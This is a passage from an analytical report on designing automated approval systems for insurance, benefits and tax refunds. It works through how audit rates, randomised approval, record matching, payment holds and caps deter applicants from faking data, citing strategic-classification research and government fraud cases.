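Making each step of faking less rewarding can also reduce it. According to *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026), Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) found that the best test may approve some people who do not qualify, because this leaves them with less to gain from falsifying.

In the earlier scoring example, eligible people have true scores of at least 70, approval is worth 1 and each point costs 0.05 to fake. With a sharp threshold of 80, the last point needed to reach it is worth a great deal. The office could instead let the software approve applicants at random, with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at a score of 60 to 1 at a score of 80.

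Each extra point then raises the chance of instant approval by five percentage points. An ineligible person already has a 10 percent chance of being approved by a reviewer, so the extra point is worth 0.045 to them. Faking it costs 0.05, so nobody has a reason to fake anything.

| | Sharp threshold of 80 | Chance rising from 60 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible people the software approves | Everyone with a true score above 62 | On average, a quarter of those above 60 |
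| Eligible people who go to a reviewer | 28% | 8% |
| Who fakes | Many ineligible people and a few eligible ones | Nobody |

If ineligible people's scores are spread evenly in this range, the graded rule wrongly approves fewer than a third as many as the sharp threshold does, and it makes fewer eligible people wait. The randomness is also easier to defend on an approve-only pathway than in a system that refuses people, because an unlucky eligible person still gets a human decision. The office would have to prevent applicants from repeatedly withdrawing and resubmitting to get a lucky result.

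The graded rule works only because faking is equally burdensome for everyone in the example. Someone whose burden is 0.02 per point will fake a score of 80 from a true score as low as 35 under either rule. A gentler slope would deter that person but would approve more ineligible people who had not faked anything.

### When abilities to fake are very unequal

No rule of this kind, however clever, can cope if abilities differ enough. Qian and Yu prove this in a model of hiring, where generative AI has made polished applications cheap. Each applicant has three traits:

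- **Observable quality**, *z*, such as credentials and work history, which the employer sees.
- **Hidden quality**, *x*, which also matters for the job but which only the applicant knows.
- **Manipulation ability**, *θ*, which is also private and has no value to the employer.

The employer announces a rule and hires a fixed share of applicants. Each applicant then submits a report, *r*, about her hidden quality, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. An honest or modest report is free, and an inflated one costs

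*c*((*r* − *x*)/*θ*)

where *c* rises ever more steeply. Getting the job is worth 1 to her. Qian and Yu judge a rule by the value of the people it hires minus what all the applicants spend on inflating their reports.

Their proof compares two applicants with the same observable quality. Anna has more hidden quality and Ben has more manipulation ability. Whatever the rule, Anna's chance of being hired can exceed Ben's by at most

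*c*((*x*₁ − *x*₂)/(*θ*₂ − *θ*₁))

If Anna's hidden quality is 0.9, Ben's is 0.4 and *c* is the square of the number in brackets, an ability gap of 1 limits her advantage to 25 percentage points. A gap of 5 limits it to one percentage point. As abilities spread out, most pairs of applicants have large gaps, and reports stop being useful to the employer. The best rule then hires almost exactly the same people as a ranking on observable quality alone. Qian and Yu call this "strategic feature collapse". Frankel and Kartik had shown a similar result for simple weighted scores, but the new proof covers every possible rule, including those that approve at random.

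An improvement that helps everyone equally does not cause the collapse by itself, so the effect of AI depends on whether it widens the gaps between people. Qian and Yu cite evidence that AI writing tools help weaker writers most, which could narrow the gaps. That evidence also fits poorly with their assumption that manipulation ability is unrelated to hidden quality among people with the same observable quality.

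### The two-track rule

Reports keep some value as long as abilities are finite, and Qian and Yu's "dual-track" rule captures nearly all of that value when the spread is large. The employer hires applicants with high observable quality without asking them for a report. It raises the cutoff for this track slightly to free some places, which certain applicants below the cutoff can compete for by submitting a very strong report.

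The required report is so strong that only people close to the highest manipulation ability in their group will attempt it. With the squared cost used above, an applicant qualifies if

*x* − *a* ≥ *H* − *θ*

where *H* is the highest ability in the group and *a* is a cutoff for hidden quality. Someone 0.1 short of the highest ability needs hidden quality at least 0.1 above the cutoff. The second track therefore admits people who are both excellent and very good at inflating reports, and they spend nearly everything the job is worth to them on getting in. An excellent applicant who is bad at self-promotion stays out.

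The gain from reports is small, though it is larger when people differ less in their ability to manipulate. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hiring on observable quality alone is worth 1.375, and perfect knowledge of hidden quality would raise that to about 1.76. If manipulation abilities among the people below the cutoff span a range ten times as wide as hidden quality does, reports add roughly 0.001 by their formula.

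An approve-only pathway works similarly, passing strong cases with solid data immediately and giving others a second chance. But Qian and Yu's employer has a fixed number of jobs, so everyone hired through the second track displaces someone from the first, whereas an insurer can pay every valid claim. Their second track is also another test of what applicants write about themselves, while a human reviewer can telephone the plumber and learn things that do not depend on anyone's skill at writing reports. The second route on an approve-only pathway is therefore much more valuable than theirs, provided that reviewers seek new evidence instead of rereading the file.

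Qian and Yu also found that an employer who ignores applicants' costs may keep demanding reports that no longer affect whom it hires. In the extreme case, applicants spend almost the full value of the job on these reports. An insurer that asks for photos it can no longer trust burdens honest customers in a similar way, though to a lesser degree.

### Matching applications against records

Qian and Yu assume that nobody can fake observable quality. An office comes closest to meeting this assumption when it checks an application against a record that someone else keeps, such as a tax return, a bank account or a death register. It can also ask a third party, such as an employer or a doctor, to confirm a statement.

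Records from before a program began are particularly useful. A business that hears in May 2020 about a loan based on turnover cannot change the tax return it filed in 2019. Lying in a record may also cost the applicant money. A firm that exaggerates its profits to a lender may get a bigger loan, but if it exaggerates them to the tax office, it will usually owe more tax. This protection disappears when the tax office pays out money on false claims, as it did with the Australian refunds.

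Matching can be fast, as the Swiss banks that checked turnover automatically in 2020 showed. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an automated identity check for a consumer credit product. The check used to take staff several days, but software now settles about four in five cases on the same day. That figure comes from consultants who worked on the system, and it measures speed, not accuracy. The paper also reports that an outdated policy left in the system's files caused it to require checks for customers who no longer needed them.

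On an approve-only pathway, a failed match should lead to a referral, because records can be out of date or wrong. If a register lists a living person as dead, the mistake harms her much more when software can refuse her.

### Stolen identities and dishonest witnesses

A match shows that a record exists, but the applicant may not be the person it describes. Most of the stolen identities in the catheter scheme would probably have passed a check against death records. Better matching can even make identity theft more attractive, because the details of an honest person with a complete tax history become the most likely to pass. An office can make a thief obtain more than a list of names by paying only into an account in that person's name, or by writing to an address it held before the application arrived.

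Third parties can lie too, as the nurse practitioner in the California drug case allegedly did. A confirmation is generally more reliable when the person giving it has more to lose by lying. If a false letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending a doctor's career, which is worth $2 million to her, each false letter costs her an expected $2,000. A stand-in owner who fronts a supply company for a few months has no such career to lose.

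Frankel and Kartik's principle also applies here. Most applicants could not buy a false letter at any price, but a few can get hundreds cheaply from the same source. The office can count how many letters each person has signed and refer applications with letters from anyone who has signed an unusual number, rather than giving every letter the same weight.

### Eligible people with thin records

Record matching works worst for honest people who have few records. A recent immigrant may have no local tax history, and a cleaner paid in cash may have little in the bank.

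Suppose 15 percent of the 9,500 eligible applicants in the hypothetical office have thin records, and its software now approves only applications that match. It approves 80 percent of eligible people with full records and none with thin ones. Reviewers still wrongly refuse 8 percent of the eligible people they see.

| | Full records | Thin records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 8,075 | 1,425 |
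| Approved instantly | 6,460 | 0 |
| Sent to a reviewer | 1,615 | 1,425 |
| Wrongly refused | 129 (1.6%) | 114 (8%) |

Eligible people with thin records are five times as likely to be wrongly refused as other eligible people, and all of them have to wait. If software could refuse everyone without a match, all 1,425 of them would be wrongly refused. But the approve-only rule protects them only if reviewers accept other kinds of evidence. If reviewers look for the same missing records and refuse 30 percent of this group, wrongful refusals among them rise to about 430.

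The office could let the software accept substitutes for formal records, such as rent receipts or phone use. Björkegren and colleagues point out that income is hard to observe in developing countries, so a program there that insisted on formal records might approve hardly anyone quickly. But each substitute also gives ineligible people another way in, and they will choose the one that is easiest to fake. If the office has enough reviewers, it would do better to have them judge the substitutes. Otherwise, it could let the software accept substitutes only for payments too small to be worth the trouble of faking evidence.

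## Random audits, payment delays and penalties

Small payments are safer to automate because a liar gains little from them. An office can also make lying riskier by having a person check some of the applications that its software would approve. A random audit selects these applications by chance, so applicants can't avoid a check by making their applications look ordinary.

### The audit rate that deters lying

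Suppose approval is worth *V* to an ineligible applicant, faking the data costs her *c*, and she pays a penalty *F* if the office catches her. (The manipulation cost *C* in the earlier model included the risk of punishment, but *c* does not.) The office audits a share *p* of the software's approvals before it pays, and an audit always exposes a lie. She spends *c* whatever happens, receives *V* with chance 1 − *p* and pays *F* with chance *p*. On average, lying earns her

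(1 − *p*)*V* − *pF* − *c*

This is negative, so lying does not pay, when

*p* > (*V* − *c*)/(*V* + *F*)

If *V* is $1,000, *c* is $50 and *F* is $2,000, the office has to audit about 32 percent of approvals. If it cannot collect a penalty, it has to audit more than 95 percent.

If the audit comes after payment and the office cannot recover the money, the applicant keeps *V* even when she is caught. To deter her, the audit rate must then exceed (*V* − *c*)/*F*, which is 47.5 percent in the example. If there is also no penalty, no audit rate deters her.

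The table gives the rates for other amounts, with *c* still at $50 and *F* at $2,000 where there is a penalty.

| Value of approval | Audit before payment | Audit before payment, no penalty | Audit after payment, money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | 50% | 3% |
| $300 | 11% | 83% | 13% |
| $1,000 | 32% | 95% | 48% |
| $3,000 | 59% | 98% | Impossible |

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive the same formula for a caught applicant who loses the approval and also pays a penalty. They assume that applicants know the audit rate. Applicants who underestimate the rate will act on their lower estimate, so an office should publish the rate and keep secret only which applications it will audit.

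Real audits need higher rates than these because auditors miss some lies. If they recognize only half, about as many as the professionals in Milliman's test of faked damage photos, the required audit rate rises from 32 to 63 percent. Without a penalty, even auditing everyone would not be enough. Uncollected fines also raise the required rate. By August 2023, the Australian tax office had recovered about 6 percent of what it billed for false refunds. At that rate of collection, a $2,000 fine deters only as much as a $120 fine, and the office has to audit 85 percent of approvals.

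The human reviewer on an approve-only pathway slightly lowers the audit rate needed to deter lying. In the earlier example, an ineligible applicant who submits honest data still has a 10 percent chance of approval, and she gives up that chance if she lies. The necessary audit rate therefore falls from 32 to 28 percent.

### Why audits deter identity thieves so little

Audits deter identity thieves far less than applicants who use their own names and can lose money, a professional license or their freedom. A thief loses only what he paid for the stolen details. If those cost $5, an office would have to audit more than 99.5 percent of $1,000 payments to make the theft unprofitable. Auditing a thief's claim usually stops only that claim.

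Proof of identity instead makes the fraud harder to carry out. The IRS gives some taxpayers a secret number, without which a thief cannot easily file a return in their name. It had issued 6.6 million such numbers by March 2026, according to the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA, 2026). The IRS received about 140 million individual returns that season, so most taxpayers still lacked this protection.

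### Choosing whom to audit

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) shows the problem with relying on software to pick the most suspicious applications for audit, even though random audits can look wasteful by comparison. In the paper's model, an agency knows some facts about each applicant, and the applicant reports the rest. Lying has no consequences unless an audit exposes it, so all lies that pass the threshold benefit the applicant equally. Applicants will therefore tell whichever kind of lie auditors neglect.

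The best policy is to audit, at the same rate, everyone who could have gained by lying. It skips people who would have been approved whatever the true values of their self-reported data, and it always checks a report that cannot be true. Suppose an office has 1,000 approvals worth $1,000 each and can carry out 200 audits. Auditing all approvals at the same rate gives a rate of 20 percent, which is too low to deter lying. If 400 of the applicants would have qualified on government records alone, the office can audit the other 600 at a rate of 33 percent, which is just enough.

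Estornell and colleagues also prove that without audits, an agency can keep people honest only by ignoring what they report about themselves. Finding out who could have gained by lying is NP-hard in general. Checking whether any audit policy would make everyone truthful is even harder, even with two applicants, though it is manageable for some common scoring rules.

Their equal rate depends on every lie costing the same. If a faked photo costs $50 and a false doctor's letter costs $600, photos need an audit rate of 32 percent and letters only 13 percent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model allows a separate rate for each kind of information. The calculation is easy when each applicant has only one way to cheat. When people can switch between photos and letters, checking only one does little good, and finding the best use of a fixed number of audits is NP-hard. A fast method still exists if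 the office can buy any number of audits at a set price and cares only about deterrence.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also consider applicants who differ in how much they would lose if caught. A single audit rate deters those with the most to lose. The best rate usually leaves some others cheating, because deterring them would cost more than it saved, so remaining fraud doesn't prove that the audits have failed.

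### What a small sample can measure

Measuring wrongful approvals takes far fewer audits than deterring them. If 1 percent of approvals are wrongful, 300 random audits have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The result is almost the same whether the office made 10,000 approvals or 10 million, but it depends on the auditors recognizing lies. If they miss half, the chance falls to 78 percent, and the office needs about 600 audits to bring it back to 95 percent. Auditors who only reread the paperwork, as Medicare's did, may find nothing wrong in a sample full of invented treatments.

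In the hypothetical office described earlier, 0.3 percent of the software's approvals were wrongful at first, and 4.3 percent were after ineligible applicants learned to pass it. The overall approval rate hardly changed, but a sample of 300 approvals would contain about one wrongful approval before applicants learned this and 13 afterward, a difference a manager could hardly miss.

Those 300 audits cover only 4 percent of the office's approvals, too few to deter anyone with $1,000 to gain. Auditing 32 percent would take about 2,200 checks and add roughly 70 percent to the reviewers' workload. An office that cannot take on that much work should still audit the small sample, and it must choose the files at random, because auditing only suspicious files reveals nothing about lies in files that look ordinary.

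### Honest people who fail an audit

Suppose auditors wrongly accuse 5 percent of the honest applicants they check. At an audit rate of 32 percent, the hypothetical office would accuse about 105 of the 6,650 eligible people its software approves. Raising the rate to 50 percent would increase that to about 165 without deterring anyone else, because applicants already have no incentive to lie at 32 percent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, in a simple version of their model, accuracy is highest at exactly the audit rate needed to deter lying.

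A heavier penalty allows fewer audits. With a fine of $18,000, an audit rate of 5 percent is enough, and the office accuses about 17 honest people instead of 105. But their fines total about $300,000, up from $210,000, and an $18,000 fine could ruin someone who could have paid $2,000.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm prefers few audits and the harshest penalty allowed, because it does not bear the harm to people it wrongly accuses. A planner who counted that harm would choose more audits and milder penalties. If lying became more profitable, the planner would audit more rather than raise penalties.

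### Approving at random

Chance can also decide applications, as in the graded rule described earlier, which approved middling scores by lottery. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a simple example in which half of the applicants are unqualified and score 1, and the other half are qualified and score 2, the highest possible score. Raising a 1 to a 2 costs half of what approval is worth.

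If the institution approves only people with a 2, everyone without one will fake it, and half of the institution's decisions will be wrong. It could instead approve every 2 and half of the 1s. Faking would then raise an applicant's chance of approval by 50 percentage points, which is worth no more than faking costs, so nobody fakes and the institution gets 75 percent of its decisions right. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, some rule that gives nobody a reason to fake always does best when rules are judged on both accuracy and what qualified people spend on faking.

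In the same example, an audit would do better than a lottery because it gives the institution new information about the applicant. If the institution checked slightly more than half of the people with a 2 before approving them, nobody would fake, even without a penalty, and every decision would be correct. The advantage of a lottery is that it needs no auditors.

Lotteries are also hard to sustain. Once everyone is honest, the institution can see who is unqualified and has a reason to stop approving them. Braverman and Garg prove that every lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation. They add that the law may require identical outcomes for identical applicants. They suggest giving the institution less precise data instead, which in some cases also prevents faking. This is easier to enforce than a promise to ignore good data.

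Audits that succeed as a deterrent find almost nothing, so a manager looking for savings may cut them. A legislature that wants lasting deterrence could set a minimum audit rate in law.

### Holding payments

A payment hold gives slower checks time to finish. It works against fraud that can be detected within days, for example through a second claim in the same name or a complaint from the victim of identity theft.

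The IRS holds tax returns that its identity theft filters select. TIGTA (2026) reports that the filters selected about 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025. The IRS stopped $7 billion in fraudulent refunds over those two years, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds but needs data earlier*. Of the returns selected in 2024, 52 percent were legitimate. If the share was similar in 2025, the filters selected about 3.9 million legitimate returns over the two years, or one for every $1,800 of fraud stopped. Whether stopping that fraud justifies holding legitimate returns depends on how long the honest taxpayers waited.

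A payment delay caught very little fraud at the US Social Security Administration. In April 2025 the agency began placing a three-day hold on benefit claims made by phone so that it could check them for fraud. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that the check found two probable frauds in more than 110,000 claims and slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25 percent. In an internal document quoted by Fortune (2025), agency staff wrote that the hold delayed benefits "despite an extremely low risk of fraud." The agency dropped the hold the following month.

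Applicants can wait out a payment delay. A thief with hundreds of claims in progress loses little from a three-day delay, while an honest person may need the money for rent. A fixed delay is worthwhile only if some check will finish before the delay ends.

### Caps and limits on attempts

An office can cap the amount that its software may approve, which prevents large single losses and makes lying less rewarding. In the table above, cutting the automatic payment from $1,000 to $300 reduces the necessary audit rate from 32 to 11 percent.

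Cheats respond by splitting one large claim into several small ones, or by choosing cheap items and billing for many, as the catheter group did. The cap therefore has to apply to each person's total over a period as well as to each claim. The cap also makes honest people with the largest losses wait for a reviewer, and they may need the money most. The office can help them by paying the capped amount at once and the rest after the review.

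Limits on repeated attempts stop people from probing the software or reapplying in the hope of being approved by chance. In the earlier example, three independent attempts gave an ineligible person an 84 percent chance of approval. If only her first attempt can go through the software and reviewers decide the others, her chance falls to 56 percent. An honest person who mistyped her income has to wait for a reviewer but keeps her right to apply.

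She can get around the limit by applying under another name, or to another lender if lenders do not share records. The office may also misread the results. When the Social Security Administration blocked suspicious phone requests to change bank details, up to 72 percent of the people it flagged did not try again. The agency called this a strong sign that many of the attempts were not legitimate. Nextgov/FCW points out that some may have been legitimate callers who gave up.

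### Linked applications and frozen sources

Separate applications can share a bank account, an address or a device. In 2012 the inspector general told Congress that 4,157 suspect tax refunds, worth $6.7 million, had gone into ten bank accounts (Cohn, 2012). According to the Journal of Accountancy, the IRS had resisted limiting each account to one refund because several people may share an account.

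Since January 2015, the IRS has limited direct deposits to three refunds per account and sent any further refunds as paper checks, which The Tax Adviser (2014) said would take about four weeks. Like a referral, the limit delays the extra refunds without refusing them. TIGTA later found that programming errors had allowed 5,516 deposits over the limit, worth almost $13.5 million.

With the limit in force, a group would need 1,386 accounts to collect those 4,157 refunds. Three refunds of average size would still bring in about $4,800 per account, so opening more accounts in stolen names may well be worthwhile. Honest families who share an account wait longer because of the limit. That wait may have grown since the IRS began moving away from paper checks in 2026. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), an independent official within the IRS, reports delays of six weeks or more for people who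 needed a paper check.

Freezing every claim from a source after one proven lie is much more powerful. Sparrow wanted Medicare to investigate the source of false claims, and a simple calculation supports his approach. Suppose a sham supply company bills $200 a claim. The insurer pays claims one at a time, audits a share *p* of them before payment, and stops paying the company once an audit finds a false claim. On average, the company collects on (1 − *p*)/*p* claims before the freeze. At an audit rate of 1 percent, it collects on 99 claims, for a total of $19,800.

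The catheter group paid $200,000 for one of its companies. If a failed audit froze the company's payments, auditing one claim in 1,000 would have made that purchase unprofitable, even without a penalty. Without a freeze, the insurer would have to audit nearly every claim. But the company could send thousands of claims on its first day, so the insurer would also have to delay payment until the first audits finished. The group could also buy cheaper companies or hide its false claims among real ones. And a freeze wouldn't stop a thief who uses each stolen identity once, unless the office can link the claims.

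Mistakes also do more harm when one bad finding freezes payments to a source. Suppose an honest clinic submits 5,000 claims a year, and auditors check 1 percent of them and misjudge one honest claim in 100. The clinic then has a 39 percent chance of a freeze within a year. One bad finding should therefore lead to a quick investigation of the clinic, with a date by which payments resume unless the insurer finds more. A freeze also hurts people who merely dealt with the source, like the Dutch parents who had used a suspect childcare agency, and a larger source has more such people. CBS News' *Trump administration halts $1 billion in Medicaid payments to California and Minnesota* (2026) describes a pause that covered $867.5 million for one state and $199 million for the other.

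### When delay amounts to refusal

An applicant can lose as much from a delay as from a refusal. A visa to attend a wedding is useless if it arrives afterward, and so is approval for urgent surgery if it comes too late. An eligible person may also give up if the wait is burdensome enough.

An applicant may also be unable to reach anyone who can end the delay. When the IRS suspends a return over suspected identity theft, the taxpayer has to verify their identity, and many call an IRS phone line to do so. The National Taxpayer Advocate reports that the IRS answered 19 percent of the 2.4 million calls to that line in the 2026 filing season. Victims of actual identity theft waited about 20 months for the IRS to resolve their cases.

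A flag can do a lot of harm even without a refusal. In 2025, Britain's tax office, HMRC, used flight records to look for parents who had moved abroad and were still receiving Child Benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, stopped each family's payments immediately, and then asked for proof that they lived in the UK. It confirmed 38 percent as ineligible. Another 59 percent, or about 14,000 families, were eligible or were removed from the exercise after HMRC checked payroll records. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic of Ireland, so the flight records did not include their return.

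In its pilot, HMRC checked payroll records before contacting anyone, but it later dropped this step because it thought the check was too complicated for temporary staff. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent the traveler a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long, on average, eligible families had waited for their payments to resume.

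When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it restored the payroll check and gave families a month to reply before stopping their money. In a letter to the UK Parliament (2026), it reported that almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39 percent in the first round. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that warning people first protected cheats.

An office can test whether its referrals act as refusals by following a random sample of referred applicants, including those who drop out. It should find out how many were eligible, and how many of those got a decision while it was still useful to them. Final approval rates leave out everyone who gave up.

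The approve-only laws deal with delay unevenly. The final version of the Texas Legislature's SB 815 covers only findings that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. Queuing a request is not such a finding, so the act does not stop software from doing it. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals" and requires a qualified person to approve any denial for lack of medical necessity, but its rules do not mention delay.

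Under Nebraska law, AI may not be the sole basis for a decision to "deny, delay, or modify" care, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). Iowa and Washington have similar wording. Most plausibly, this wording lets an insurer refer a request automatically but not leave it waiting much longer than a human review requires. Taken literally, it could forbid any referral that software makes on its own, since every referral takes time, but that reading makes little sense in Washington, where the same act lets algorithms process and approve requests.

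Texas's act exempts fraud detection, as the stricter Senate version also did, so an insurer may let software hold a request that looks fraudulent, provided the software plays no part in finding the care unnecessary. The boundary is easy to blur, because a program that flags a doctor for ordering too many scans is also assessing whether patients needed them. The state insurance commissioner may inspect an insurer's software at any time, and could start by counting how many of its fraud flags lead to a finding of fraud and how many lead to a denial on medical grounds.
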